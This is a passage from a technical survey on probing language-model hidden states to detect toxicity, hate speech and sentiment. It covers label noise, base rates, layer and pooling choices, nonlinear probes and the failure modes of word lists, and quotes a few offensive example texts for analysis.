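Some studies replace human labels with a classifier's output. For *LiSeCo*, Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) trained probes on 30,000 Jigsaw comments to steer what a model writes. The toxicity labels came from an existing RoBERTa classifier, which had itself been trained on Jigsaw data. The probes' accuracy of about 90% therefore measures how well they reproduce the classifier's labels. The toxicity scores in RealToxicityPrompts also come from a classifier. Such labels are more consistent than human labels because a classifier gives the same text the same score every time, so they may be easier for a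 probe to predict, even where they are wrong.

### One comment, two labels

Basile and colleagues quote a tweet that their annotators labeled not hateful: "Karma is a bitch she ll get around these brainless heartless assholes!" The writer is angry at some unnamed people for something inhumane, but doesn't attack women or immigrants as a group, so the label is right under HateEval's definition. According to *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?* (2024), the Jigsaw comments use essentially the definition of toxicity from the first section, and the same tweet is almost certainly toxic under that definition.

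A tweet can also be labelled "hateful" without being obviously rude. Another tweet in HateEval with that label claims that nobody in a detention centre is innocent and adds a hashtag calling for deportation. It contains no swear word, and a rater looking only for rudeness could reasonably let it pass. A probe that learned Jigsaw toxicity perfectly would get at least one of these two tweets wrong on HateEval, and any such error would not be evidence about the language model.

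Two studies can label the same comment differently even when they use the same dataset and the same votes. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) counts a Civil Comments item as toxic if most raters thought so. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) sets the threshold at 0.3. If two of six raters call a comment toxic, it is non-toxic in the first study and toxic in the second.

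With so few raters, chance matters a lot as well. Suppose 40% of all possible raters would call a certain comment toxic, and six of them vote. The probability of at least *k* toxic votes is

$$P(\text{votes} \ge k) = \sum_{j=k}^{6} \binom{6}{j}\, 0.4^{j}\, 0.6^{6-j}$$

Under majority rule, the comment needs four of the six votes to be labeled toxic, which happens 18% of the time. With a threshold of 0.3 it needs only two, which happens 77% of the time. Six other people could have produced the opposite label without anyone making a mistake. One way to keep the information about how the votes split is to train on the vote share. The logistic loss from the first section accepts any $y_i$ between 0 and 1, and *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* trained its classifiers this way.

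Labels that name a group are just as inconsistent across datasets. In *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026) trained linear classifiers to detect which group a text concerns. Jigsaw's labels mark every group that a comment mentions, while those in SBIC and the Implicit Hate Corpus mark only groups that the text attacks. "My Muslim neighbour fixed my fence" would count as a positive example for Muslims in Jigsaw but not in SBIC. A "Muslim" probe trained on Jigsaw therefore learns to detect mentions of Muslims, while one trained on SBIC learns to detect attacks on them. Results varied most between models when SBIC was the training set. The researchers suspect that inconsistent labels are the cause, and they also note limited agreement among SBIC's annotators.

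*What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?* (Dragomir, 2026) tested two chat models on the same examples under seven definitions of hate speech, drawn from platform rules, law and theory. Overall performance stayed fairly stable, but the errors fell on different examples. The models misclassified some context-dependent examples under every definition, so differences in definition can't explain those errors. The study is a bachelor thesis on prompted chat models, so it is only suggestive for probes, but two probes with the same accuracy under two definitions may well flag different people's comments.

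Raters may also label a comment differently when they can see what it replies to. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) uses a collection of Civil Comments posts that five raters relabelled with the parent comment in view, and 9,903 of these posts are usable. "You would say that" could be banter or an insult, and a probe given only the reply can't distinguish the two. Restoring the context requires the training file, because the two official test files contain replies without their parents.

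### How wrong labels limit a score

Label noise lowers the measured accuracy even of a perfect probe. Let *a* be the probability that the probe is right, and let *e* be the probability that a test label is wrong. Assume that label errors are independent of the probe's errors. The probe and the label agree in two cases: the probe is right and the label is too, or the probe is wrong and so is the label. Measured accuracy *m* is therefore

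$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = a - e(2a-1)$$

A probe with a true accuracy of *a* = 0.95 has a measured accuracy of 94.1% when the label error rate *e* is 1%, and 84.2% when it is 12%. A perfect probe scores 1 − *e*.

These numbers look a lot like the scores for film reviews and hateful tweets in the previous section. The LLaMA-2-13B probe of Jin and colleagues scored 93.9% on the STSA reviews and 83.9% on HateEval. If the STSA labels were perfect and the probe were equally good at both tasks, wrong labels on 11.4% of the HateEval tweets would explain the whole gap:

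$$e = \frac{a-m}{2a-1} = \frac{0.939-0.839}{2(0.939)-1} = 0.114$$

So label noise could produce a gap of this size. To find out whether it did, someone has to measure *e* by having people label the texts again.

*Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that an average of 3.4% of test labels were wrong in ten popular datasets, including Amazon Reviews and several image collections. At that rate, a probe that is really right 95% of the time would score 91.9%. The earlier work also found that correcting the labels changed which models scored highest.

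For toxicity, Zhu and colleagues come closest to measuring how often labels are wrong. They turned each text into a vector with a sentence-embedding model and looked at the labels of its nearest neighbours. A comment labelled "non-toxic" is suspicious if most of its neighbours are labelled "toxic". Their program flagged 4.82% of the toxicity labels in Civil Comments. In-house annotators then rechecked 1,000 flagged comments and 1,000 random unflagged ones, and disagreed with the original label on 415 of the flagged comments and 189 of the unflagged ones.

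The paper concludes that the program found 69% of the errors, since 415 is 69% of 604. But half of the comments in this sample were flagged, compared with fewer than 5% in the full dataset. Weighting the two groups by their real size gives

$$0.0482 \times 0.415 + 0.9518 \times 0.189 \approx 0.020 + 0.180 = 0.20$$

On these figures, the in-house annotators would dispute roughly one label in five, and the program would catch only a tenth of those.

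An *e* of 20% would be alarming, but it can't be the *e* in the formula. If 20% of labels had flipped at random, at least 20% of comments would carry the label "toxic", even if every comment were in fact harmless. In the data that Zhu and colleagues used, only 14% do. The disagreements must therefore lean in a particular direction, and the likeliest reason is that the in-house annotators applied a stricter standard than the crowd. (The program's own estimate runs into the same problem. It implies that annotators labelled 29.7% of the truly harmless comments as toxic, which is also impossible if only 14% have that label.)

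Systematic label errors affect a probe differently from random ones. One Civil Comments item asks how to stop a hurricane and adds, "It's a silly and flawed analogy." It was originally labeled toxic, and Zhu and colleagues' program corrected the label. They also mention that some annotators of tweets call a post harmful only if it contains openly offensive words. A probe that learns this habit from its training labels will repeat the annotators' mistakes, which will be scored as correct because the test labels contain the same mistakes. Measured accuracy then overstates true accuracy and can exceed 1 − *e*.

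Relabeling a small random sample is enough to get a rough estimate of *e* for one's own test set. If two people carefully relabel 200 texts and find 12% of the labels wrong, the 95% margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points either way. The sample has to be random because rechecking only the texts where the probe disagrees with the label misses every wrong label that the probe agrees with.

### What a program that never flags anything scores

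The never-flag program from the first section has an accuracy of one minus the base rate. This baseline depends on choices the researchers made, sometimes without discussing them.

Annotators labeled only about 10% of Basile and colleagues' tweets as hateful. The team then chose tweets for the released dataset, HateEval, so that about 42% were hateful. This lowers the never-flag program's accuracy from 90% to 58%, which makes HateEval a better test but also makes its scores look worse. At the original 10%, the never-flag program would have scored higher than every HateEval probe in the previous section.

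The share of Civil Comments labelled toxic depends on the vote threshold. *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?* kept two harmless comments for every toxic one and then halved the set, which left 72,167 toxic comments. The full training file should therefore contain twice as many, 144,334. *"You" Is Not Toxic* counts 1,804,874 comments in that file, so 8.0% are toxic. With the 0.3 threshold of Zhu and colleagues, the share is 14%. (They also describe the classes as roughly ten to one, which would make it 9%.) A classifier that never flags a comment would therefore drop from 92% to 86% accuracy when the threshold moves, although the comments and votes stay the same.

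These base rates help to interpret the Jigsaw probes of Yang and colleagues, who listed no share of toxic comments beside their accuracies. Their recipe used 561,808 comments. To balance the classes they would have needed about 281,000 toxic ones, nearly twice as many as the whole Civil Comments training file contains at a base rate of 8%. So they probably didn't balance them. One way to take the baseline into account is to ask what share of its errors a probe avoids:

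$$g = \frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

where *A* is the probe's accuracy and $A_0$ is the accuracy of always giving the more common answer. The table assumes that 8% of the comments were toxic and that Jin and colleagues' tweets kept HateEval's 42% share of hateful ones.

| Probe | Accuracy | Baseline | Share of baseline errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B on STSA | 93.9% | about 50% | 88% |
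| LLaMA-2-13B on HateEval | 83.9% | 58% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-2B on Jigsaw | 96.1% | 92% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B on Jigsaw | 92.6% | 92% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B on Jigsaw | 91.0% | 92% | −13% |

The best Jigsaw probe is 12 points more accurate than the HateEval probe, but on these assumptions it beats its baseline by less, and the Mistral probe does worse than a program that ignores the text.

The Mistral probe had still learned something, since subtracting its direction made the model's output less toxic. *g* can also understate how useful a probe is. A probe that is right on 90% of toxic comments and 90% of harmless ones has 90% accuracy at any base rate. If 8% of comments are toxic, that is below the 92% baseline, yet the probe catches nine out of ten toxic comments. It is therefore better to report balanced accuracy, the average of a probe's accuracy on each class. This probe gets 90% and the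 never-flag program gets 50%, whatever the base rate. AUC doesn't depend on the base rate either.

Cheng and Amo Alonso balanced their 30,000 comments between toxic and harmless, so a program that never flags a comment would score about 50%. Their middle-layer probes still reached about 90% on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. These results are better evidence than Yang and colleagues' that hidden states separate toxic Jigsaw comments from harmless ones, although the labels came from a classifier.

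Scores on a balanced or resampled dataset are weak evidence of performance in use, where harmful texts are usually rare. When only the training set is balanced, it is also easy to overlook that the test set has a different base rate. *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?* trained on data that were one-third toxic but kept the original test split. The rate of toxicity in such training data is far higher than in the texts the probe will classify, so its threshold needs adjusting.

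### Texts that never reach the test set

Sentiment datasets usually leave out borderline examples. IMDb contains only reviews that gave a film at most 4 or at least 7 stars out of 10, and SST-2 drops the sentences that annotators rated neutral. A probe on these datasets never has to classify a sentence like "a decent film with a weak ending". Toxicity datasets mostly keep their borderline examples, such as a comment that two of six raters marked as toxic.

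Dropping borderline texts from a dataset can raise a probe's accuracy substantially. As a made-up example, suppose 20% of texts are borderline, and a probe labels 60% of those and 95% of the rest correctly. Its accuracy on the full set is 88%. If the dataset's makers drop the borderline texts, the same probe scores 95%.

*LiSeCo* shows that the usual gap between sentiment and toxicity can reverse. Its toxicity probes reached about 90% and its sentiment probes only a little over 80%, with the same models, token (the last) and number of texts. The sentiment set mixes tweets with film, Yelp and Amazon reviews, 7,500 of each. Cheng and Amo Alonso removed the three-star reviews from Yelp and Amazon, but they kept neutral tweets and counted them as "not negative". They then rescored every text with a classifier trained on tweets.

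The resulting sentiment scores are spread from 0 to 1, while the toxicity scores are mostly near the two ends. A cutoff of 0.5 therefore separates many texts with similar scores in the sentiment set, but very few in the toxicity set. Sentiment isn't always easy to read, and this difference alone could make it harder here, though the four mixed sources and the tweet-trained scorer may also contribute.

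Zhu and colleagues did something close to dropping the doubtful items and comparing toxicity scores. They fine-tuned BERT, an older language model from Google, on the original labels, then tested it on all test items and on only those where the original label matched the one their program assigned. They used Civil Comments and several sets of conversations with a chatbot.

| Dataset | Metric | All items | Disputed items dropped |
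|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, toxicity | F1 | 69.8% | 72.5% |
| Civil Comments, identity attack | F1 | 49.8% | 55.4% |
| BeaverTails | Accuracy | 88.4% | 91.6% |
| SafeRLHF | Accuracy | 86.0% | 90.2% |
| Anthropic Red-Team | Accuracy | 79.3% | 82.1% |
| Anthropic Harmless | Accuracy | 49.7% | 48.0% |

Scores rise by 3 to 6 points in every row except the last. For SafeRLHF, the program flags 4.46% of the labels as suspect and accuracy rises by 4.2 points, about as much as if BERT had got every flagged item wrong.

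This is good evidence that a small number of items can hold a score down, but weaker evidence that those items have wrong labels. On the flagged Civil Comments items, the in-house annotators sided with the original label 585 times out of 1,000. The program picks out texts whose neighbours have the other label, and such texts are difficult for most classifiers even if their labels are correct. So part of the gain comes simply from an easier test. The filter also differs from IMDb's, which removes texts in the middle of a rating scale. The closest equivalent for toxicity would be to drop Civil Comments items with split votes and keep the near-unanimous ones. (A probe trained and tested on those would be the fairest one to set beside a film-review probe.)

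Correcting the training labels helped as well. On the 2,000 comments that the in-house annotators had rechecked, BERT's F1 rose from 47.3% with the original training labels to 53.9% with the program's corrected ones. GPT-2's rose from 41.3% to 55.2%. Both models were fine-tuned, so a linear probe might gain more or less.

The Anthropic Harmless row shows how a dataset can make a task impossible. In the original data, people compared two conversations and chose the more harmless one. Zhu and colleagues split each pair, labeling the winner harmless and the loser harmful, so if both conversations were bad, one was still labeled harmless. The two often differed only in the last reply. BERT scored 49.7%, which is chance. A probe trained on these labels would probably fail too, and someone who didn't know how the labels were made might conclude that the model has no representation of harm.

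HateEval's official test set shows that the split matters too. The best of 69 entries for English reached a macro-F1 of only 65.1%, and the three leading systems all misclassified the same 19.1% of the tweets. In 89% of these cases they flagged a harmless tweet, such as one in which someone fondly quotes her mother calling herself a "bitch". Most of the training tweets about women came from an earlier collection than the test tweets, and testing on a separate collection is generally harder than testing on a random split of one pool. The systems date from 2019 and were much weaker than today's models, so the difference from Jin and colleagues' accuracy of 83.9% isn't all due to the split.

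### Dialect and the annotators' habits

Some disagreements between raters depend on who wrote the text. Sap and colleagues found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) that classifiers trained on widely used datasets flagged tweets in African American English up to twice as often as other tweets. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect, so some of the original labels reflected the annotators' unfamiliarity with the dialect rather than what the writers meant.

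A probe can pick up this bias only if the hidden states contain information about dialect, and in several models they do. Schröder and colleagues trained a linear layer to recognise African American English in tweets. Four of the six model families for which they obtained a result scored above 0.9 in area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The layer did no better than chance on OpenAI's embedding models, and its training did not converge on many other models. If the hidden states encode dialect and the toxicity labels correlate with it, logistic regression will give dialect some weight, because doing so lowers the training loss.

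Held-out accuracy won't reveal annotators' dialect bias, since the same annotators labeled the test set. A probe that uses dialect may even score higher than one that doesn't. Removing random label noise from the training set won't fix the bias, because the bias isn't random.

The check that works is to count false flags separately for each group of texts. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), a study of how raters' own identities affect their labels, points out that 22% of the comments in Civil Comments are labeled for the identities they mention, which makes the dataset convenient for this check. If the probe wrongly flags 4% of harmless comments overall but 12% of harmless comments that mention gay people, it has learned to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity. To run the check for a dialect, the test texts need new labels from people who speak it. Under the original labels,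 some harmless tweets would count as toxic, so the probe's false flags on them would look correct.

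## Choosing the model, the layer, the token position and the classifier

Noisy labels limit how high any probe can score. How close a probe gets to that limit depends on the model, the layer, how it pools the tokens, and the classifier. Pooling can change the score a lot, while the choice of layer or classifier usually shifts it by only a point or two, unless the layer is a very early one. Better choices tend to raise scores on easy and hard datasets alike, so most of the gap between the datasets remains.

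### The best layer changes with the dataset

In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) trained probes at every layer of three Llama chat models, using three sets of film reviews and the Emotion dataset. In the largest model, which has 32 layers, probes on the last token did best at layer 14 for SST-2, layer 11 for IMDB and layer 4 for Emotion.

The best layer also changed with the pooling method. With pooling over all tokens, it was layer 3 for SST-2 and layer 0 for Emotion. This is probably because attention takes several layers to carry information from the whole text to the last token, while pooling over all tokens collects it directly.

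Di Palma and colleagues' scores cast doubt on their conclusion that the middle layers represent positive and negative sentiment best. With the same pooling and logistic regression, layer 3 reached 96.05% on SST-2 and layer 14 reached 95.99%, a difference of one review in 1,821. When scores vary this little between layers, the highest-scoring layer may be no better than a dozen others.

Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, measured how much choosing the layer improves the detection of harmful prompts. They probed nine open chat models, with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters, on seven safety benchmarks. Probes on the final layer had an average AUC of 0.933, and probes on a layer chosen using part of the training data had 0.941. The three Gemma models gained about 0.015, and the six Llama and Qwen models gained 0.005 or less. The final layer is therefore an acceptable default, but trying every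 layer takes little extra compute, since one pass through the model produces all the hidden states.

### Why reporting the best of 40 layers inflates the score

Suppose a model has 40 layers, and a probe at any of them would classify 84% of all tweets correctly. On a test set of 1,200 tweets, each probe's measured accuracy will typically be off by about one point, purely by chance. A researcher who tests all 40 probes and reports the highest score is reporting the luckiest one. Its expected score is roughly

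$$a + c_K\,\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

where *a* is the true accuracy, *n* is the number of test texts, and ρ is the correlation between the measured accuracies of any two layers. The constant $c_K$ is the expected maximum of *K* independent standard normal values, about 2.16 for 40 layers. The correlation matters because neighbouring layers make many of the same mistakes, and luck that all layers share can't favour one over another.

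For *a* = 84%, the best of 40 layers overstates accuracy by this much:

| Test texts | Uncorrelated layers | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.9 points | 3.5 points |
| 1,200 | 2.3 points | 1.0 point |
| 10,000 | 0.8 points | 0.4 points |

The value of 0.8 is only an example. The formula also assumes that all layers are equally good, which is the worst case. HateEval comes close to this case, because accuracy in LLaMA-2-13B barely changed across the upper three quarters of the model.

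This error can create a false gap between datasets. With a correlation of 0.8, a dataset with 100 test texts would look 2.5 points easier than one with 1,200, even if the probes were equally good on both.

The error also grows with the number of options. For their largest model, Di Palma and colleagues could choose from 2,304 combinations of six pooling methods, twelve classifiers and 32 layers on each dataset. They describe only a training and a test split and list the combinations with the highest accuracy, so they appear to have chosen them on the test set. Differences of less than a point between their film-review scores therefore mean little.

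The remedy is to fit a probe at every layer on training data, choose the layer on validation data, and use separate test data only once, for the final score. Researchers should also use the validation data to choose the pooling, classifier and regularisation strength λ. The best layer varies between datasets, so they should choose it separately for each one. Near-duplicates should stay in the same part of the split, as Sim and Park ensured with XSTest, a benchmark that pairs safe prompts with similar-looking unsafe ones.

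### Combining several layers

A probe can also use all layers at once. The simplest method Sim and Park tested fits a logistic regression at each layer, then a second one to the resulting scores. Their own method, Geometry-Lite, also measures how close a prompt's hidden state is to the average safe and unsafe prompt and to its nearest neighbours in each class. It summarises these measurements across layers in 39 numbers, which go into a final logistic regression.

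| Method | AUC, all benchmarks | Unsafe prompts caught at 3% false flags | AUC, three hard benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 0.941 | 56.4% | 0.868 |
| Layer scores combined | 0.954 | 64.1% | 0.886 |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 64.3% | 0.883 |

Geometry-Lite's AUC is only 0.014 higher than that of the best single layer, but if a filter may wrongly flag at most 3% of safe prompts, Geometry-Lite catches about 80 more of every 1,000 unsafe prompts. AUC covers all thresholds, including many that nobody would use, so it can hide differences at the thresholds that matter.

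In an ablation of Geometry-Lite, Sim and Park kept only the 21 features that mostly describe which side of the safety boundary a prompt is on and how far away it is. These features alone did almost as well as the full method, with an AUC of 0.954. Features describing how the scores change from layer to layer added almost nothing.

Sim and Park identified BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF as hard benchmarks before comparing methods. Every method's AUC was about 0.07 lower on these three than on the full test set. Combining layers raised AUC by about as much on the hard benchmarks as on the full test set, so the difference remained.

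### Last token, average or learned weights

Averaging the hidden states has a simple consequence for a linear probe. The score of the average is the average of the scores that the probe would give each token:

$$w\cdot\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t\Big)+b \;=\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(w\cdot h_t+b\big)$$

Suppose an insult scores +6 and every other token scores −0.5. In a ten-token comment the average is +0.15, so the probe flags the comment. In a 20-token comment the average is −0.175, so the probe misses the same insult. Real models dilute the insult less than this, because attention passes information about it to later tokens. Still, averaging is better for detecting an opinion expressed throughout a review than a single insult in a long comment.

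Reading only the last token avoids this dilution, but it works only if the model has carried the relevant information forward to that token. Max pooling takes the largest value of each component across all tokens, so a single token can have a large influence, but the resulting vector mixes values from different tokens.

Di Palma and colleagues compared six pooling methods. The table shows accuracy for the best last-token probe and the best probe with any pooling method:

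| Dataset | 1 billion parameters, last token | 1 billion, best pooling | 8 billion, last token | 8 billion, best pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.5% | 94.5% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.9% | 89.4% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| IMDB | 90.1% | 94.0% | 92.7% | 95.8% |
| Emotion | 68.3% | 78.8% | 68.9% | 86.9% |

The best pooling method was usually the average or a combination of the average, maximum and minimum. The layer and classifier often differ between columns too, so the gain may not come entirely from pooling.

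On film reviews, the gain is at most four points. It is largest on IMDB, whose texts are about twice as long as those in the other datasets, so the last token may capture less of each one. The gain is much larger on Emotion, but length can't explain it because those texts are short. The 8-billion-parameter model gets its best results on Emotion from the first layer, where hidden states are still close to single words. A word like "joyful" is probably often enough to identify the label.

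In the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap between probe scores on SST-2 and Emotion shrinks from 26 points with the last token to 9 with the best pooling. Testing only the last token would therefore greatly overestimate how hard it is to read emotions from this model. Di Palma and colleagues didn't test toxic text, so toxicity probes might gain much less from pooling.

One method, called attention pooling, weights tokens unequally by a fixed rule, without training. On IMDB, with the smallest model, it reached 93.96%, compared with 94.00% for a plain average.

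### Learning which tokens and layers to read

Meyoyan and Del Corro's classifiers, whose scores appeared in an earlier section, can learn these weights from labelled data. Their Llama model produces 29 vectors per token, one from the input and one from each of its 28 layers, with 3,072 numbers in each. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore yields 8.9 million numbers. Meyoyan and Del Corro reduce them in two stages:

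1. Within each layer, they combine the vectors of all tokens into one summary vector, which gives 29 summaries.
2. They combine the 29 summaries into a single vector and pass it to a linear classifier.

Direct pooling takes an average or maximum at both stages. The version with about 100,000 parameters, called a scoring attention gate, gives each vector $x_i$ a weight $\alpha_i$ and adds up the weighted vectors:

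$$s_i = \tanh(u\cdot x_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad v = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$$

Each layer has its own learned vector *u* in the first stage, and the second stage has one more. Since tanh keeps every $s_i$ between −1 and 1, no token can get more than $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the weight of another. In a 200-token prompt, a one-token insult can get at most 3.6% of the weight, compared with 0.5% in a plain average, so the gate reduces dilution but can't remove it.

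The largest version, with 35 million parameters, uses self-attention. It lets the vectors exchange information before it pools them.

Meyoyan and Del Corro attribute the learned versions' higher scores on ToxicChat mainly to which tokens and layers the classifier reads. But they always used the same mechanism for both, so their results don't show whether tokens or layers matter more. Using the gate for tokens and a plain average for layers, and then the reverse, could show this.

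Their ablations vary the size and training settings of the classifiers. Self-attention versions with 18 to 283 million parameters all had an F1 between 82.8% and 84.5% on ToxicChat, and F1 did not rise steadily with size. On SST-2, accuracy varied from 89.9% to 95.4%, but AUC stayed between 0.990 and 0.992, so the low accuracies must come from badly placed thresholds.

The simpler versions were very sensitive to the learning rate, which sets the step size in training. Across the settings that Meyoyan and Del Corro tried, the area under the precision-recall curve on ToxicChat ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9 for both direct pooling and the gate. For an ordinary logistic probe, it's safer to run a standard solver until the fit stops improving.

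Meyoyan and Del Corro also looked at how the gate weighted the layers. For toxic prompts that it flagged correctly, the weight was spread over layers 17 to 28. For harmless prompts that it correctly let through, most of the weight was on layers 27 and 28. Positive film reviews in SST-2 had the same spread as the toxic prompts, so the pattern isn't specific to toxicity and doesn't show that toxicity takes shape from layer 17 onwards.

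The learned versions take longer to run. On one graphics card, the language model alone took 26 milliseconds per prompt. Direct pooling added 3 milliseconds, the gate 4 and self-attention 14. Running a separate guard model with 8 billion parameters before the language model brought the total to 123 milliseconds.

### Is the information missing, or just not linearly readable?

A hidden state can contain information that no linear probe can extract. For example, it might encode whether a text praises or attacks someone, and whether the target is a persecuted minority or a hate group. Attacking the minority is hateful, and so is praising the hate group. The other two combinations are not.

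If the hidden state stores these features along two separate directions, the four kinds of text form the corners of a square, with the two hateful kinds at opposite corners. No straight line can classify more than three of the four correctly. But if praise and hate group count as +1, and attack and minority as −1, the product of the two features is +1 for hateful texts and −1 for harmless ones, so a classifier that can multiply the features separates the texts perfectly.

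One can investigate why a linear probe scores low by comparing it with a small nonlinear probe on the same hidden states and a fine-tuned version of the whole model, all trained on the same data.

| Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Fine-tuned model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | High | The information is in the hidden state, but a linear probe can't read it |
| Low | Low | High | This layer or pooling method loses information that the model can learn to extract from the text |
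| Low | Low | Low | The labels are unreliable, the texts lack context, or the model is too weak |

Each classifier needs its own tuning on validation data. With few training examples, a nonlinear probe may overfit and score low even though the model's activations contain the relevant information.

Larger models gained little from fine-tuning on the Implicit Hate Corpus, which fits the last row best, although that study didn't include a truly linear probe.

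Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, compared linear and nonlinear probes on harmful prompts from WildGuardMix. They averaged the hidden states over tokens and chose between two layers of each model on validation data. Their polynomial probe takes a linear probe and adds higher powers of the averaged hidden state *z*, measured along further directions *u*:

$$s = b + w\cdot z + \sum_{k=2}^{5}\sum_{r=1}^{64}\lambda_{k,r}\,(u_{k,r}\cdot z)^k$$

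The squared terms contain products of components, so this probe could solve the praise-and-attack example. Oldfield and colleagues also trained a small neural network (an MLP). The F1 scores are averages over five training runs:

| Model | Linear, validation | Linear, test | MLP, test | Polynomial, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 97.8% | 88.0% | 88.5% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 95.8% | 85.5% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
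| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.4% | 86.7% | 87.9% | 88.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.1% | 83.2% | 83.8% | 84.5% |

The polynomial probe's overall test scores are only 0.04 to 1.35 points higher than the linear probe's. With about 1,700 test prompts, the smaller differences could easily be chance. For these models, a linear probe can therefore recover most of the information that the nonlinear probes extract from the averaged hidden state. For some categories of harmful prompt, however, the polynomial probe's accuracy is up to ten points higher.

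The drop from validation to test is far larger, at about 10 to 12 points for all four linear probes, and the nonlinear probes recover little of it. The validation prompts are a random part of the training set, while the test prompts come from the dataset's official test split.

For the small Llama model, pooling may hurt performance more than the linear boundary does. Meyoyan and Del Corro used the chat version of this model on the same dataset. Their direct pooling scored about the same as Oldfield and colleagues' linear probe, but their gate scored 1.5 points higher than the polynomial probe, and their self-attention scored four points higher than that probe. The two studies trained their classifiers differently, so this comparison is rough.

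To reduce the computation a polynomial probe needs, Oldfield and colleagues computed the linear score first and added higher-order terms only for prompts where the probability was still uncertain. This often matched the full polynomial's performance with only slightly more computation than a linear probe.

Even a clear difference between linear and nonlinear probes is weak evidence of how a model organises its hidden states. Kutluozen and colleagues argue that high linear-probe accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for a linear representation. If a model stores more features than its hidden state has dimensions, their directions overlap, and a linear probe can fail even though each feature has its own direction.

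A probe can be accurate even when the property it detects accounts for little of the variation in the hidden states. Kutluozen and colleagues found that in the image model DINOv3, linear probes explained 88% of the variation in objects' positions, but those positions explained only 18% of the variation in the hidden states. They tested only image models, so the numbers may be quite different for language. A moderator can still use a direction that accounts for little of the variation, as long as it detects harmful content reliably.

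Their experiments also show why a baseline needs its own tuning. Probes on an untrained copy of the image model explained 33% of the variation in position with a fixed regularisation penalty, but 66% with a tuned one. The fixed penalty made the benefit of training the model look much larger than it was.

### Model size and toxic pretraining text

Monitoring a particular chatbot requires probing the model it runs on, but any open model will do for classifying comments, and a fairly small one may be enough. Sim and Park's single-layer probes reached an AUC of 0.926 on Llama with 1 billion parameters, 0.947 with 8 billion and 0.958 with 70 billion. For Gemma, AUC rose only from 0.947 with 2 billion parameters to 0.951 with 27 billion.

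Chat training seems to have little effect on how accurately probes detect sentiment. Di Palma and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of the smallest Llama model and found that accuracy differed by less than 1.5 points on every dataset, with neither version consistently better.

A model's pretraining text might matter more for toxicity, because developers often filter toxic text out. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering makes toxicity harder to read from the model. They pretrained several versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Each version was trained on the same amount of filtered web text, plus posts from the forum 4chan that made up between 0% and 25% of the total.

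The researchers expected a model to represent a rarely seen concept along a direction that overlaps with the directions of other concepts. They found this in a tiny artificial model, where the overlap shrank as they added examples of the rare pattern.

For the comparison in OLMo-1B, the team probed attention heads, the parallel units that make up each layer's attention step. The model has 384 heads, 16 in each of its 24 layers. The team ran 8,960 ToxiGen statements through the models, recorded each head's output at the last token, and trained a linear probe for each head on four fifths of the statements. They measured each probe's accuracy on the rest, using human toxicity labels.

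Average accuracy was higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained without it (p = 0.0002). Chance variation between heads is unlikely to explain the difference, but the average gain is only about one point (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18, presumably in percentage points). Li and colleagues consider the best heads more important than the average, and more heads reached high accuracy in the model trained with 4chan text. That helps with steering, which adjusts only the most accurate heads to make the model's output less toxic.

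The experiment also can't separate the effect of toxic text from the effect of more text. The researchers kept the amount of filtered text constant, so adding the 4chan text increased the training data from 20.1 billion tokens to 25.7 billion. A third model, trained with 5.6 billion tokens of harmless forum posts instead of the 4chan text, would have shown whether toxicity mattered. Even if toxic text caused the whole one-point gain, that gain is small compared with the gap of 6 to 8 points between SBIC and the Implicit Hate Corpus in the earlier comparison of frozen models.

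## Finding out whether a probe reads single words or meaning in context

A probe can use the best layer, pooling and classifier and still amount to a weighted list of rude words. Such a list is enough to score well on some datasets, so in-dataset accuracy can't show whether the probe has learned anything more.

### Where a word list works and where it fails

Many toxic comments contain a swear word or slur that rarely appears in harmless ones. A probe that responds to these words will do well on a dataset full of open abuse, but it will get texts like these wrong:

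| Kind of text | Example | Hateful? | Word list's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit hate | "Funny how bikes vanish whenever the Roma are in town." | Yes | Harmless |
| Quotation | "A man on the bus called my sister a filthy immigrant." | No | Hateful |
| Reclaimed slur | "So proud of my queer little family." | No | Hateful |
| Counter-speech | "Anyone who calls refugees vermin should be ashamed." | No | Hateful |

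The remark about bikes contains no abusive word, and a reader has to know the stereotype to see the accusation. In the other examples, the writer reports an insult, condemns people who use one, or uses a reclaimed slur with pride. To classify these correctly, a probe needs hidden states that reflect the writer's attitude to the word as well as the word itself. Even that may not be enough for a reclaimed slur, because the right label can depend on who is writing, which the text may not reveal.

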